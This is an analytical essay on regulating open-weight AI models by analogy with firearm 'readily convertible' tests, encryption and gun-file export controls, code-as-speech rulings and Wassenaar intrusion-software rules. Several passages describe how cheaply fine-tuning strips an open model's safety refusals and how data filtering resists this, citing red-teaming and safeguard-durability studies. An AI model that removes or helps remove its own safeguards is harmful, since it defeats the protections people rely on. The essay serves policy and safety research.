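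The first step catches a fuel pump for a truck designed for military use, because the truck is controlled. The third condition releases the pump if the same pump is already used in a civilian van in production. The release still applies if the maker reshapes the mounting to fit the military engine, since the regulations disregard a change of form made solely for fit. But if engineers redesign the pump to keep working in deep water, its performance no longer matches that of the van's pump. The maker must then either show from its design records that it also intended the new pump for civilian trucks, or export it under the military truck's controls.

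The test works well for a company with good records. But it can also classify two identical pumps differently because only one maker wrote down its plans for civilian use, at least until the pump is used in a civilian truck that is in production.

In June 2025, ATF moved towards a similar test for imports. It used to judge a gun barrel by the firearm it came from, but now asks whether the barrel can go into a gun suitable for sport. ATF proposes to write this test into its regulations and extend it to frames and receivers. Almost any AI model would pass such a test, because one acceptable use is enough.

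### The regulated part of an AI system

A working AI system usually combines base weights trained by the original developer with later fine-tuning and agent software that lets the model use tools and carry out a task in steps. The base weights are most like a receiver, because the system cannot run without them and few organisations can afford to produce powerful ones. Agent software is closer to a trigger or a magazine, because it greatly affects performance but is cheap to make and easy to swap.

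"Specially designed" would be a poor test for agent software. Most such software works with many models, so the third or fourth condition would release it from control even if its author wrote it for crime. The test depends on which other products a part works with, regardless of the harm it helps to do. "Peculiarly responsible" is more useful because testers can check it. They can run the same model with the special software and with an ordinary alternative, and see whether the dangerous ability disappears with the alternative.

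Fine-tuned versions are the hardest to classify. There are thousands of them, so a regulator could not examine each one, but exempting them all would let anyone escape the rules with a little extra training. Officials have used compute thresholds, as the Commerce Department did in its short-lived 2025 rule. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 normally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. These thresholds spare small firms much paperwork, but they are a poor guide to danger because people can change a model's behaviour with far less compute.

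The closest match to a conversion device is a small file of changes to a model's weights whose only purpose is to stop the model refusing requests. A law could prohibit such files, with an exception like the one for parts that have other uses. Sites that host the files would probably comply, but the law would do little to stop users who can make the changes themselves. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1 percent for less than $200. Controlling the conversion device but not the item it converts therefore makes less sense for models than for rifles.

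### As shipped or as modified

In a 2026 pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism, a group that works against terrorists' use of the internet, tested models as shipped. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to single written requests for harmful help. About a third of the answers gave real assistance beyond what an ordinary search would return. The models complied with 17 percent of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42 percent of the same requests when they came from a supposed researcher.

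Outsiders had removed the safeguards from two of the 27 models, and these two complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. The pilot covered only 26 of the benchmark's 152 types of misuse. It also allowed no follow-up questions, so a persistent user would probably get more out of the models with intact safeguards. The pilot mainly measured whether models complied. A model that complies can still give poor answers, and removing safeguards sometimes damages a model's other abilities.

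Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tested how capable the model could be made in two dangerous fields, biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) report that they removed the model's refusals and also trained it in both fields. For biology, they gave it web browsing and rewarded success on tasks related to creating threats. For hacking, they trained it on competition problems in which a player has to break into a system.

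The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already placed below its High level in both fields. It might have added slightly to the biology capabilities already available from other open models. Zhang correctly reports the study's conclusion that the release could add new biological risk, but leaves out how small OpenAI thought the addition was. OpenAI's engineers knew the model and had excellent equipment, so their result is better evidence than a test of the model as shipped. But they were also deciding whether to release their own product, and later attackers may have better methods.

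Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a defence can look much stronger than it is if its designers test it against only a few kinds of attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, May 2026) reported that later methods were vulnerable too. By July 2026 researchers had removed refusals from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, so size alone doesn't protect a model.

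A developer can instead keep dangerous material out of the training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on tests of that knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

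The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted this training, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few dozen steps. But filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplied with the question or that a search tool found.

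A model trained to refuse resembles a disabled machinegun because it still has the underlying ability, which the user only has to restore. A model trained on filtered data is more like an ordinary rifle that has to be converted, since it never learned the material and the user has to add it.

### The eight factors for a filtered model

ATF's factors can be applied to a model like those in *Deep Ignorance*, using some figures from the formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens. Training each model on about 550 billion tokens took 6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10^22 operations. The longest attack, on 300 million tokens, takes 6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million, or about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, roughly 1/1,800 of the compute used to train the model. An A100 chip running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do that in a little over a day.

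| Factor | Evidence for a filtered model | Easy to convert? |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About a day on one chip for the longest attack; minutes to supply documents | Yes |
| Ease | Substantial resistance to 10,000 training steps, but none to supplied documents | Depends on the method |
| Expertise | The user must choose suitable texts and spot wrong answers; the study did not test this with people | Probably not for a novice |
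| Equipment | One data-centre chip for a model this small; many more for the largest models | Depends on size |
| Parts availability | The missing part is specialised text, some of it in published research | Partly |
| Expense | Probably under $200 in chip rental; nobody has priced the search for texts | Probably |
| Scope | The added text equals about 0.05 percent of the original | Yes |
| Feasibility | Further training may weaken other skills | Uncertain |

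The attempt to convert the model largely failed, yet four of the factors (time, equipment, expense and scope) make it look easy to convert, mainly because computing is cheap for a model this small. A quick, cheap attempt that largely fails should not count as ready conversion, but ATF's list does not obviously include the chance of success. A regulator who applied the factors to AI would have to add it.

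A filtered model is easier to convert when the user can supply it with documents instead of retraining it. ATF considers the tools and instructions that come with an unfinished frame, and a regulator could likewise test a filtered model together with a search tool and a library of published papers. If the model then performed as well as an unfiltered one, filtering would be little reason to put it in a lower category. The user would still have to find and recognise the right material, which may stop a novice but not a trained biologist.

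The answer therefore depends on who does the converting. The eight factors describe the work involved, and Zhang's attributes of an attacker, such as skill and money, help identify who could do it. Gorsuch had in mind a person with no specialised knowledge, who would be too weak an attacker to assume for open weights, because one expert can do the work and post the result for every novice to download.

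The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small, and a larger one might work out some of the filtered material from related science. The tests measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not success in a laboratory. Filtering would probably work less well against hacking, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming.

A regulator could reasonably treat removable refusals and missing knowledge differently. For refusals, it should test the model with its safeguards off, because removing them is so inexpensive and reliable that measuring the cost again for each release would add little. For missing knowledge, it could define a standard attack, giving a skilled team a stated budget, ordinary search tools and a fixed number of days, and classify the model by what the team achieves. The attack would serve as a benchmark, as the starter gun did in *VanDerStok*, and a developer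 could run it before deciding whether to publish.

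## Published code, gun files and model weights

A regulator that judged a model too dangerous to publish would still have to stop its developer from posting a file. The US government has tried to restrict the posting of two other kinds of file. It controlled encryption software in the 1990s, and since 2013 it has been in legal disputes over files for making guns with a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine. In both cases, publishers argued that code is speech, and copies spread before the disputes were resolved.

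### The published exclusion

Under the published exclusion, US dual-use export controls normally stop applying to information and most software once they are available to the public. Official guidance in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) gives the example of a scientist who wants to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. The scientist needs no licence, because the exclusion also applies to technology "made public by the transaction in question".

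Because export controls exclude published material, an engineer may break the law by emailing a controlled design to one colleague abroad but not by publishing it for everyone. This protects science, but it exempts the widest form of distribution. The Commerce Department followed the same principle in 2025 when it left published weights out of its entry for AI models. The exclusion for published material has two written exceptions, encryption software and gun files.

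### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. Its main users were once armies and diplomats, and the State Department kept encryption software on the Munitions List. By the 1990s banks and web browsers needed it too, and the department generally let companies export mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and an attacker can find the right one by trying them all. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long, or seven and a half years for a computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour. American customers could buy products with 128-bit keys, which have far too many possible values to search this way.

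Regulators could check key length as easily as barrel length, but limits on it became outdated as quickly as those on computer speed. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke the encryption on a message from the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in less than three days with a machine that cost under $250,000.

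Philip Karn, an engineer, exposed a different weakness in 1994 when he asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code for several encryption programs. (Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer translates into a form it can run.) The department had no objection to the book. When Karn asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, the department classified the disk as a munition.

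The distinction had some logic, since a buyer could use the disk almost at once but had to type in or scan the code from the book. That work was tedious, but it would not stop a determined buyer. Karn sued and lost in 1996. The judge assumed that the First Amendment's protection of speech applied to the code on the disk, but upheld the control because the government was concerned with what the software could do rather than any idea it expressed. When the Commerce Department took over encryption controls later that year, it continued to exempt printed code but reserved the option of controlling print that a scanner could read.

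### Three courts on code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had more success. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish either the source code or his paper about it (Rozenshtein, 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). In 1999 two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel in the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. They relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, test them and review each other's work. The dissenting judge called encryption source code "a building tool".

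The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and the rehearing later became moot. The opinion is therefore not binding, though lawyers still cite it for the broad claim that code is speech. The panel, however, had taken no position on object code, because it had no evidence that anyone used object code to express ideas.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs that showed how computers work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. A judge would consider what the code does only when deciding whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it.

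Orin Kerr, another law professor, objected that almost any object expresses ideas about itself. The best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it to somebody, but that doesn't make padlocks speech. This is a serious problem for the *Junger* test, which gives a judge no obvious reason to treat a padlock differently from a program.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned software that unlocks copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that code is speech because programmers can communicate with each other through it, but still upheld the ban on distributing the software. The court reasoned that Congress had restricted the code's ability to unlock a disc, which is not speech.

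### The end of the encryption controls

The government gave up most of its encryption controls before any court forced it to. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. At the end of 1998 Commerce allowed 56-bit exports without that promise, after reviewing each product once. In January 2000 it removed the limit on key length for most commercial products, again after a review.

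Publishers of public source code got easier terms. They didn't need a review, but they had to send Commerce a copy of the code or its web address by the time they posted it. Posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country. Officials gave up the power to block publication but kept a record of what people published. In 2021 Commerce dropped the notice requirement for code that uses standard cryptography.

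Encryption software never fully regained the ordinary exclusion for published material. An older version of the regulation, which ChanRobles reproduces, kept published encryption software under control and referred publishers to a licence exception. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, releases published object code from control only if the matching source code is public and meets certain conditions.

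### Defense Distributed and the 2018 settlement

Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator in May 2013. Within days the State Department told the company to take them down while officials decided whether they belonged on the Munitions List. The department treated posting as an export because foreigners could download the files. The company complied, then sued in 2015. It failed to win a temporary order allowing publication, and in January 2018 the Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal.

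The State Department then reversed its position. In a settlement that summer, it agreed to let the company publish the files and to pay about $40,000 of its legal costs. The files went back online on 27 July. Four days later, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement in a suit brought by a group of states. He ruled in November 2019 that the department had acted unlawfully, partly because it had not given Congress the required notice and had not explained why it no longer considered the files dangerous.

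Meanwhile, officials were moving most civilian firearms to the Commerce list, where the exclusion for published material would have let a company free a gun file from export control by posting it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) prevented this with a new clause, section 734.7(c). The states still distrusted the change and won another court order blocking it for gun files. The Ninth Circuit lifted that order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

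### The "ready for insertion" clause

Under the clause, software or technology for producing a firearm, frame or receiver stays under export control when someone posts it online, as long as it is in an electronic format and "ready for insertion" into a machine that can use it. The clause gives as examples G-code, which lists movements for a machine tool, and AMF, which describes an object's shape for a 3D printer. The original version, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), refers to one export category of firearms, while the eCFR now lists four.

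A Texas company that wants to post G-code for a rifle receiver on an open website therefore needs a licence. It doesn't need one to post an essay on the receiver's history or explain how the receiver works, because the bureau doesn't restrict the "communication of ideas" about such files. It also doesn't need one to give the file to another American within the United States, because the bureau doesn't regulate those transfers.

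This distinction is better than the one Karn faced. The State Department treated paper and disk differently, although both held the same text. Commerce separates files by how much work it takes to turn them into a gun, much as ATF asks whether a buyer can "readily" finish a kit. The boundary is still somewhat blurred, because even an AMF file, one of the clause's own examples, needs another routine step: printing software has to convert it into movements before a printer can use it.

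Officials usually stop controlling information once it is public, but the clause has them control a file when somebody is about to make it public, on the theory that posting it creates the danger. Anyone who wants to restrict open weights has to defend the same theory, and the clause shows how to write it into export law without restricting discussion of the subject.

### New Jersey's law and the 2026 ruling

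New Jersey went further than the federal government. In November 2018 the state made it a crime to distribute to anyone in the state, except a registered or licensed manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, magazine or other gun component. Defense Distributed was already fighting a warning letter from the state's attorney general, and it challenged the law too.

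The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, decided on 12 February 2026, is the most important recent ruling on code as speech. Judge Cheryl Krause, writing for a unanimous panel, rejected the *Junger* approach. She reasoned that code, unlike a musical score, can have a purely functional use, because it can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She compared code to aeronautical charts, which courts have treated as technical products even though they convey information.

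In the Third Circuit, a publisher must now show that its particular use of code expresses or communicates ideas. The judge considers:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom, or with what machine
- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

If a publisher shows that the First Amendment applies, the court would still have to decide whether the state's reasons justify the restriction.

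Defense Distributed failed at the first stage. It had listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, artistic and political value, but it had not explained what the files contained or how people used them. It had declined the trial judge's invitation to add those facts. Krause therefore never decided whether gun files are speech. Knapp (2026), in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, calls the result a significant victory for the state, and in practice it is, since the law remains in force. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as an opening for technology companies, because the court confirmed that some code qualifies for protection.

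On 10 August the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree about when a judge should consider what code does. They plainly do, which improves the petition's chances, but the thin complaint makes this a poor case for settling the question. The company had told the lower courts that one class of its files was "ready for insertion" into printers, the wording used in the federal clause. The petition concedes only that some of them "can be prepared for manufacturing equipment".

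In *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition for Supreme Court review, but the justices asked it to. The docket shows that the state filed its opposition on 25 November. The Court has not yet decided whether to hear the case.

### Source code, machine-ready file or neither?

No court has ruled on whether publishing weights is speech. They share some features with each kind of file.

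| | Encryption source code | Machine-ready gun file | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | A programmer, line by line | A designer, with design software | A training program, from data that people select |
| Can an expert read it? | Yes | Mostly as a shape on a screen | Barely, without running or analysing the model |
| What the user adds | A compiler and a computer | A machine, material and assembly | A standard program and enough computing power |
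| What it then does | Encrypts messages | Makes a particular gun or part | Produces text, software or commands on almost any subject |

Rozenshtein treats model weights as material for machines rather than human readers. He points out that anyone who knows a little Python can follow a toy model's source code, but even an expert learns nothing from reading its weights. Unlike Karn's textbook, a printout of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would teach its readers nothing, though at 5,000 numbers to a page it would fill 560 million pages. In Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add that no human writes the weights.

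Mark and Scher (2025) similarly conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not the resulting weights. They compare weights to object code and write that the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The panel left that question open, so the precedent is less firm than they suggest.

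In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues the opposite, that a language model's weights are data rather than instructions, and that the data represent a collection of speech that people chose. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that compiling other people's speech can itself be expression. Paradis doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the raw numbers, because nobody can read the raw contents of a digital photograph either. He limits his argument to language models and would treat a model of protein folding like other scientific data.

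The comparison to a photograph is weaker than it looks, because software that decodes a photograph shows the picture the photographer took, while a model produces sentences that its developer never wrote, read or selected. Paradis concedes that weights are much further removed from their source than a compressed file is from its own. He has a stronger point when he asks which existing legal rule makes that distance matter.

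The Third Circuit's factors would probably lead courts to treat some releases differently even though they look identical from the outside. A company that publishes weights so that customers can run a chatbot is mainly supplying a working product. A university that publishes them so that other researchers can examine the model and check a paper's results is communicating with people who study weights professionally. Kerr's padlock argument applies to the university too, but a judge who looks at actual use might well side with the university. Companies would soon describe their releases as research, and most already publish a technical report with the weights.

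Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, which would cover a chatbot's answers. This argument is stronger against banning a model than against banning publication of its weights, because if only publication were banned, people could still get the model's answers through a website. Rozenshtein makes much the same point. However, access through a website does not help a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company.

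The right to receive information is also stronger for some dangers than for others. Most of the relevant output of a model breaking into a network is commands to computers, and the Second Circuit held that instructions to a computer are never protected speech. A model explaining how to grow a pathogen, however, writes prose for a person to read. A rule aimed at hacking ability should therefore be easier to defend than one aimed at biological knowledge, although courts have long allowed limits on some especially dangerous speech, such as speech integral to a crime.

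On balance, model weights are closer to a machine-ready gun file than to published code, because people download them mainly to run them, using free and widely available software. But a gun file makes one kind of object, while a language model produces mostly language, so the gun-file precedents don't settle how weights should be classified.

### What a judge would ask of a restriction

If weights are speech, the outcome depends on how strictly a court examines the restriction. Under intermediate scrutiny, which the courts chose in *Junger* and *Corley*, the government needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein expect a rule based on hazardous capabilities to pass this test. They would expect it to fail if officials rejected every safety certificate unread or set a standard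 they knew no developer could meet.

Paradis wants strict scrutiny, under which the government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. He accepts that national-security laws sometimes survive it. A compute threshold would be harder to defend than a capability test, because the government would have to explain why the threshold covered harmless large models and missed dangerous small ones.

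A licence requirement also stops publication before anybody has proved harm, which lawyers call a prior restraint. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because without them a court could strike down the whole scheme just when the government was trying to stop a dangerous release.

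The Supreme Court set out the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must either issue the licence or go to court. In court, the censor must prove that the film is unprotected, and the judge must rule promptly. Other cases require clear standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant or the message. The Court has since required less of permit schemes that do not depend on content. In 2002 it upheld Chicago park permit rules that had adequate standards and allowed applicants to go to court.

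The encryption controls met few of these conditions. The *Bernstein* panel objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that internal appeals had no firm deadline, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. A licensing scheme for model weights could avoid these faults by stating which capabilities require a licence, giving the agency perhaps 30 days to decide, and letting a judge review the evidence.

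Licensing model releases is harder than licensing films for two reasons. First, the standards may be secret, and a developer can't contest a standard it has never seen, such as the classified hacking tests in the June 2026 order. An agency could publish the capability and the cut-off, but show the individual test problems only to the judge and to lawyers with security clearance. Second, a release can't be undone, so if the agency missed its deadline, a later ruling would come too late. The law would need to let the agency ask a judge for a short emergency order, with evidence about the particular model.

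Mark and Scher expect courts to accept this kind of licensing if Congress passes a statute authorising it. They think a ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A licensing law should therefore cover the weights but not papers, training code or test results, just as the 2020 clause does not cover discussion of gun files.

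### Whether the controls stopped the files

An export control can fail even when it is lawful. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached other countries soon after its release in the United States in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. The following year, PGP's publishers printed the source code of a new version as a set of books and exported them legally under the exemption that Karn had encountered. Volunteers in Europe then scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program.

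The controls did affect ordinary products. Netscape offered a browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for export, and many Americans used the weak one because it was easier to download. Determined users could get strong encryption, but people who relied on their software's defaults often did not. The damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that many websites still accepted export-grade keys, so attackers could make modern browsers use encryption that was easy to break.

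The gun files spread quickly too. By Defense Distributed's count, people downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times in the two days before the company removed them in 2013, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. The company writes in its petition that "millions of downloads followed" its publication of gun files in 2012–2013 and 2018. That figure comes from a litigant, covers many files besides the Liberator, and doesn't show how many people used them to make a gun. ATF's figures on home-made guns don't show this either, since they also include guns built from kits.

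The law has changed how the company behaves. When New Jersey threatened to sue in 2018, the company took the files off its website and mailed them to customers on USB drives. It resumed online distribution in 2020, but now screens visitors and turns away people outside the United States and unlicensed people in New Jersey. People it turns away can still look for a copy elsewhere, which takes more effort than downloading from the company but not much more skill.

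The controls on encryption code and gun files did not keep them from people who wanted them, and a ban on publishing weights would probably do no better once a copy was out. A ban is most likely to work before the first release, when the developer may hold the only copies. Officials would also have far fewer publishers to watch, because few organisations can train a leading model, whereas encryption code and gun designs came from individuals and tiny companies. But Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and that their developers can publish without a US licence.

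Khawam argues that export controls can still work after release if they target the right chokepoints. Hardware is one such chokepoint for a model as large as Kimi K3, but a small model that runs on a laptop is more like PGP.

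## Export controls on intrusion software

In 2013 the Wassenaar countries agreed to control hacking tools, but their wording also covered much defensive security work. They took four years to amend the text, and the United States took more than eight to put its version into effect. A rule on AI models that can hack would have the same problem, because attackers and defenders use many of the same tools.

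### The 2013 definition

France and Britain proposed the control because of commercial spyware. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, archives of the fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them surveillance systems, according to *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (Anderson 2015), written jointly with Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and three other groups. People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they had not meant to restrict exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. Security researchers often use exploits legitimately.

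A program counts as "intrusion software" if it meets two conditions. First, it is specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". Second, it extracts or changes data, or changes the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. A note excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and a few other products.

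The text controls products "specially designed" to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. It doesn't control intrusion software itself. If it did, anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop might be exporting it. Access Now, a digital-rights group, thought this distinction was one reason people misunderstood the control.

Security testers' software routinely meets the first condition. A company hires a penetration tester to attack its network partly to learn whether its monitoring tools detect the attack. The definition's examples of protective countermeasures include sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the computer, and other standard protections in modern systems. Researchers usually have to get past these protections to prove that a flaw is dangerous.

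The second condition excludes very little. A tester extracts data even by copying a harmless file to show that a thief could have taken it. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues point out in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* (2014) that antivirus programs and remote-management software also change how other programs run. They think Detours, a Microsoft library for patching and monitoring running programs, clearly fits the definition. That seems to overlook the first condition, since Microsoft did not design Detours to hide from anything. Their argument is much stronger for testing tools, which have to evade defences.

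The list of controlled products covers the software that security testers use to create exploits and send them to a target. It also covers programs for communicating with intrusion software, including those criminals use to control botnets (networks of hijacked computers). People who respond to attacks share copies of these programs with each other, and Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) describes the threat to this sharing as a bigger concern than the loudly voiced ones.

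Vulnerability reports came under the clause on technology. A report that only names a flaw gives little help in writing an exploit, but a useful one often explains how to trigger the flaw and get past the device's protections. That explanation can amount to technology for developing intrusion software, even if the researcher sends it only to the manufacturer.

### The 2015 proposal and its critics

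The US version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), made these problems worse. It required a licence for every destination except Canada, expressly included penetration-testing products, and removed an exemption for mass-market software. Officials would by default refuse a licence for any product that had or supported "zero-day exploit capabilities", meaning the ability to use flaws that have no fix yet. The bureau expected to issue broad licences to certain users, but admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have and asked the public.

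The proposed rule received almost 300 comments. Martin and Willis (2015), writing for Google, estimated that the company would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could cover emails, bug-tracking systems and even some conversations between engineers. Google had paid outside researchers in many countries more than $4 million for reporting flaws, and it wanted a standing exception for anyone who reports a flaw to the manufacturer.

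Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Congressman James Langevin warned that a company might therefore need a licence to share details of a software flaw among its own staff, according to Defense Daily.

Some critics had supported the control in 2013. Anderson and the groups that signed with him still wanted to restrict spyware, and thought officials could do this without restricting testing tools. They noted that spyware companies sell expensive systems to a few government customers, while testing tools sell widely. They therefore proposed restoring the mass-market exemption and limiting the technology clause to transfers to governments or for military or police purposes.

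The critics disagreed about whether the international text or the American version of it was at fault. EFF (2015) argued that Wassenaar did not require what the bureau had proposed, and that Britain's version did not restrict vulnerability reporting. Bratus and colleagues blamed the international text. They proposed controlling "exfiltration software", roughly software that sends out data without the informed permission of the user or administrator. This definition fits spyware much better because permission is the main difference between a spy and a tester, but it would miss a tool that wrecks a system without copying anything.

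### The 2017 changes and the 2021 rule

The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and in March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said the United States would try to remove the controls from the Wassenaar list. That December the US delegation failed to narrow the language, according to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped negotiate the changes, explained in The Hill that changing the text required the agreement of 40 other members, all of which had already written the control into their own law.

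The members agreed on three changes in December 2017. They changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", which describes an attacker's tools more closely. They also excluded from the controls technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, and products that only deliver basic software updates.

The United States adopted the revised control in a rule published in the Federal Register (2021), which took effect in March 2022. The rule added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). Under ACE, a Boston company can sell a controlled testing tool to a German retailer without a licence. The company needs a licence to sell the tool to a Chinese retailer, unless the sale is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Chinese banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies can generally buy it without a licence,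 but the Chinese police can't. ACE is never available for embargoed countries such as Iran, or when the seller has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

The exception depends on who receives the tool and why. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) give the example of an American who trains a corporate partner's security staff in a country such as China. The training needs no licence if only the staff attend, but it needs one if the partner has invited government officials.

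One company complained that it would have to check researchers for government ties before talking to them. In its final rule in the Federal Register (2022), the bureau agreed that this would sometimes be necessary and kept the requirement. It also extended ACE's ban on unauthorised use to testing tools with encryption. These tools generally belong to the older encryption category, so an exporter could otherwise have escaped the ban by adding encryption.

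The bureau expected 1,010 shipments a year under the new entries for intrusion tools to qualify for the ACE exception and only 50 to need a licence. These figures suggest that the exception would be widely useful, whereas DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) says it depends so heavily on the facts that it would help with only a narrow set of exports. But the bureau derived the figures from general trade statistics, and they leave out most of the emails and conversations that had worried Google. The burden still looks far smaller than under the 2015 proposal, mainly because the bureau stopped treating ordinary defensive exchanges as suspect.

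### Effects on spyware

The control had an early effect on at least one seller, based on the company's own announcement. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a French company that sold zero-day exploits, said the Wassenaar changes had led it to supply only approved government agencies in approved countries. This success was odd because the negotiators had been targeting spyware systems rather than exploits.

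Documents leaked from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team in July 2015 showed that its clients included Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Russia. The European Union had adopted the control on intrusion software in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog (2015), but the client list doesn't show how many of the sales came afterwards. In 2016 Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export authorisation, so the company had to seek permission for individual sales outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged former managers of FinFisher, another spyware maker, with selling to Turkey without a licence.

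These cases show that governments could use the control against companies within their reach, but not that repressive governments got less spyware overall, since those governments could turn to other suppliers. A licence requirement also doesn't stop a sale that officials approve. Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists.

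### A rule on models that find and exploit flaws

Suppose a law prohibited the release of open-weight "models able to find and exploit software flaws". *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) suggests something similar: release controls on specific capabilities, such as "consistent success in automated exploit generation for critical vulnerabilities". The table covers each element of the simpler wording separately.

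| Words in the rule | What they cover | Defensive use they would catch |
|---|---|---|
| "find" | Any model that reviews code well | A volunteer checking a free program for mistakes before publishing it |
| "exploit" | Writing code that makes a flaw do harm | Proving that a reported flaw is real, or that a fix works |
| "software flaws" | Flaws in any program, including the user's own | A hospital testing its own patient-record system |
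| "models" | The whole weights file, whatever else it can do | Sorting security alerts or analysing a captured virus with the same model |
| "release" | Publication to everyone | Responders working offline on data they can't send to an outside company |

Removing "find" from the rule would help a lot, because a model that can only point out mistakes in code is useful to an attacker but leaves them much of the work. Removing "exploit" instead would make the rule much too broad, since nearly every good programming model can find some flaws.

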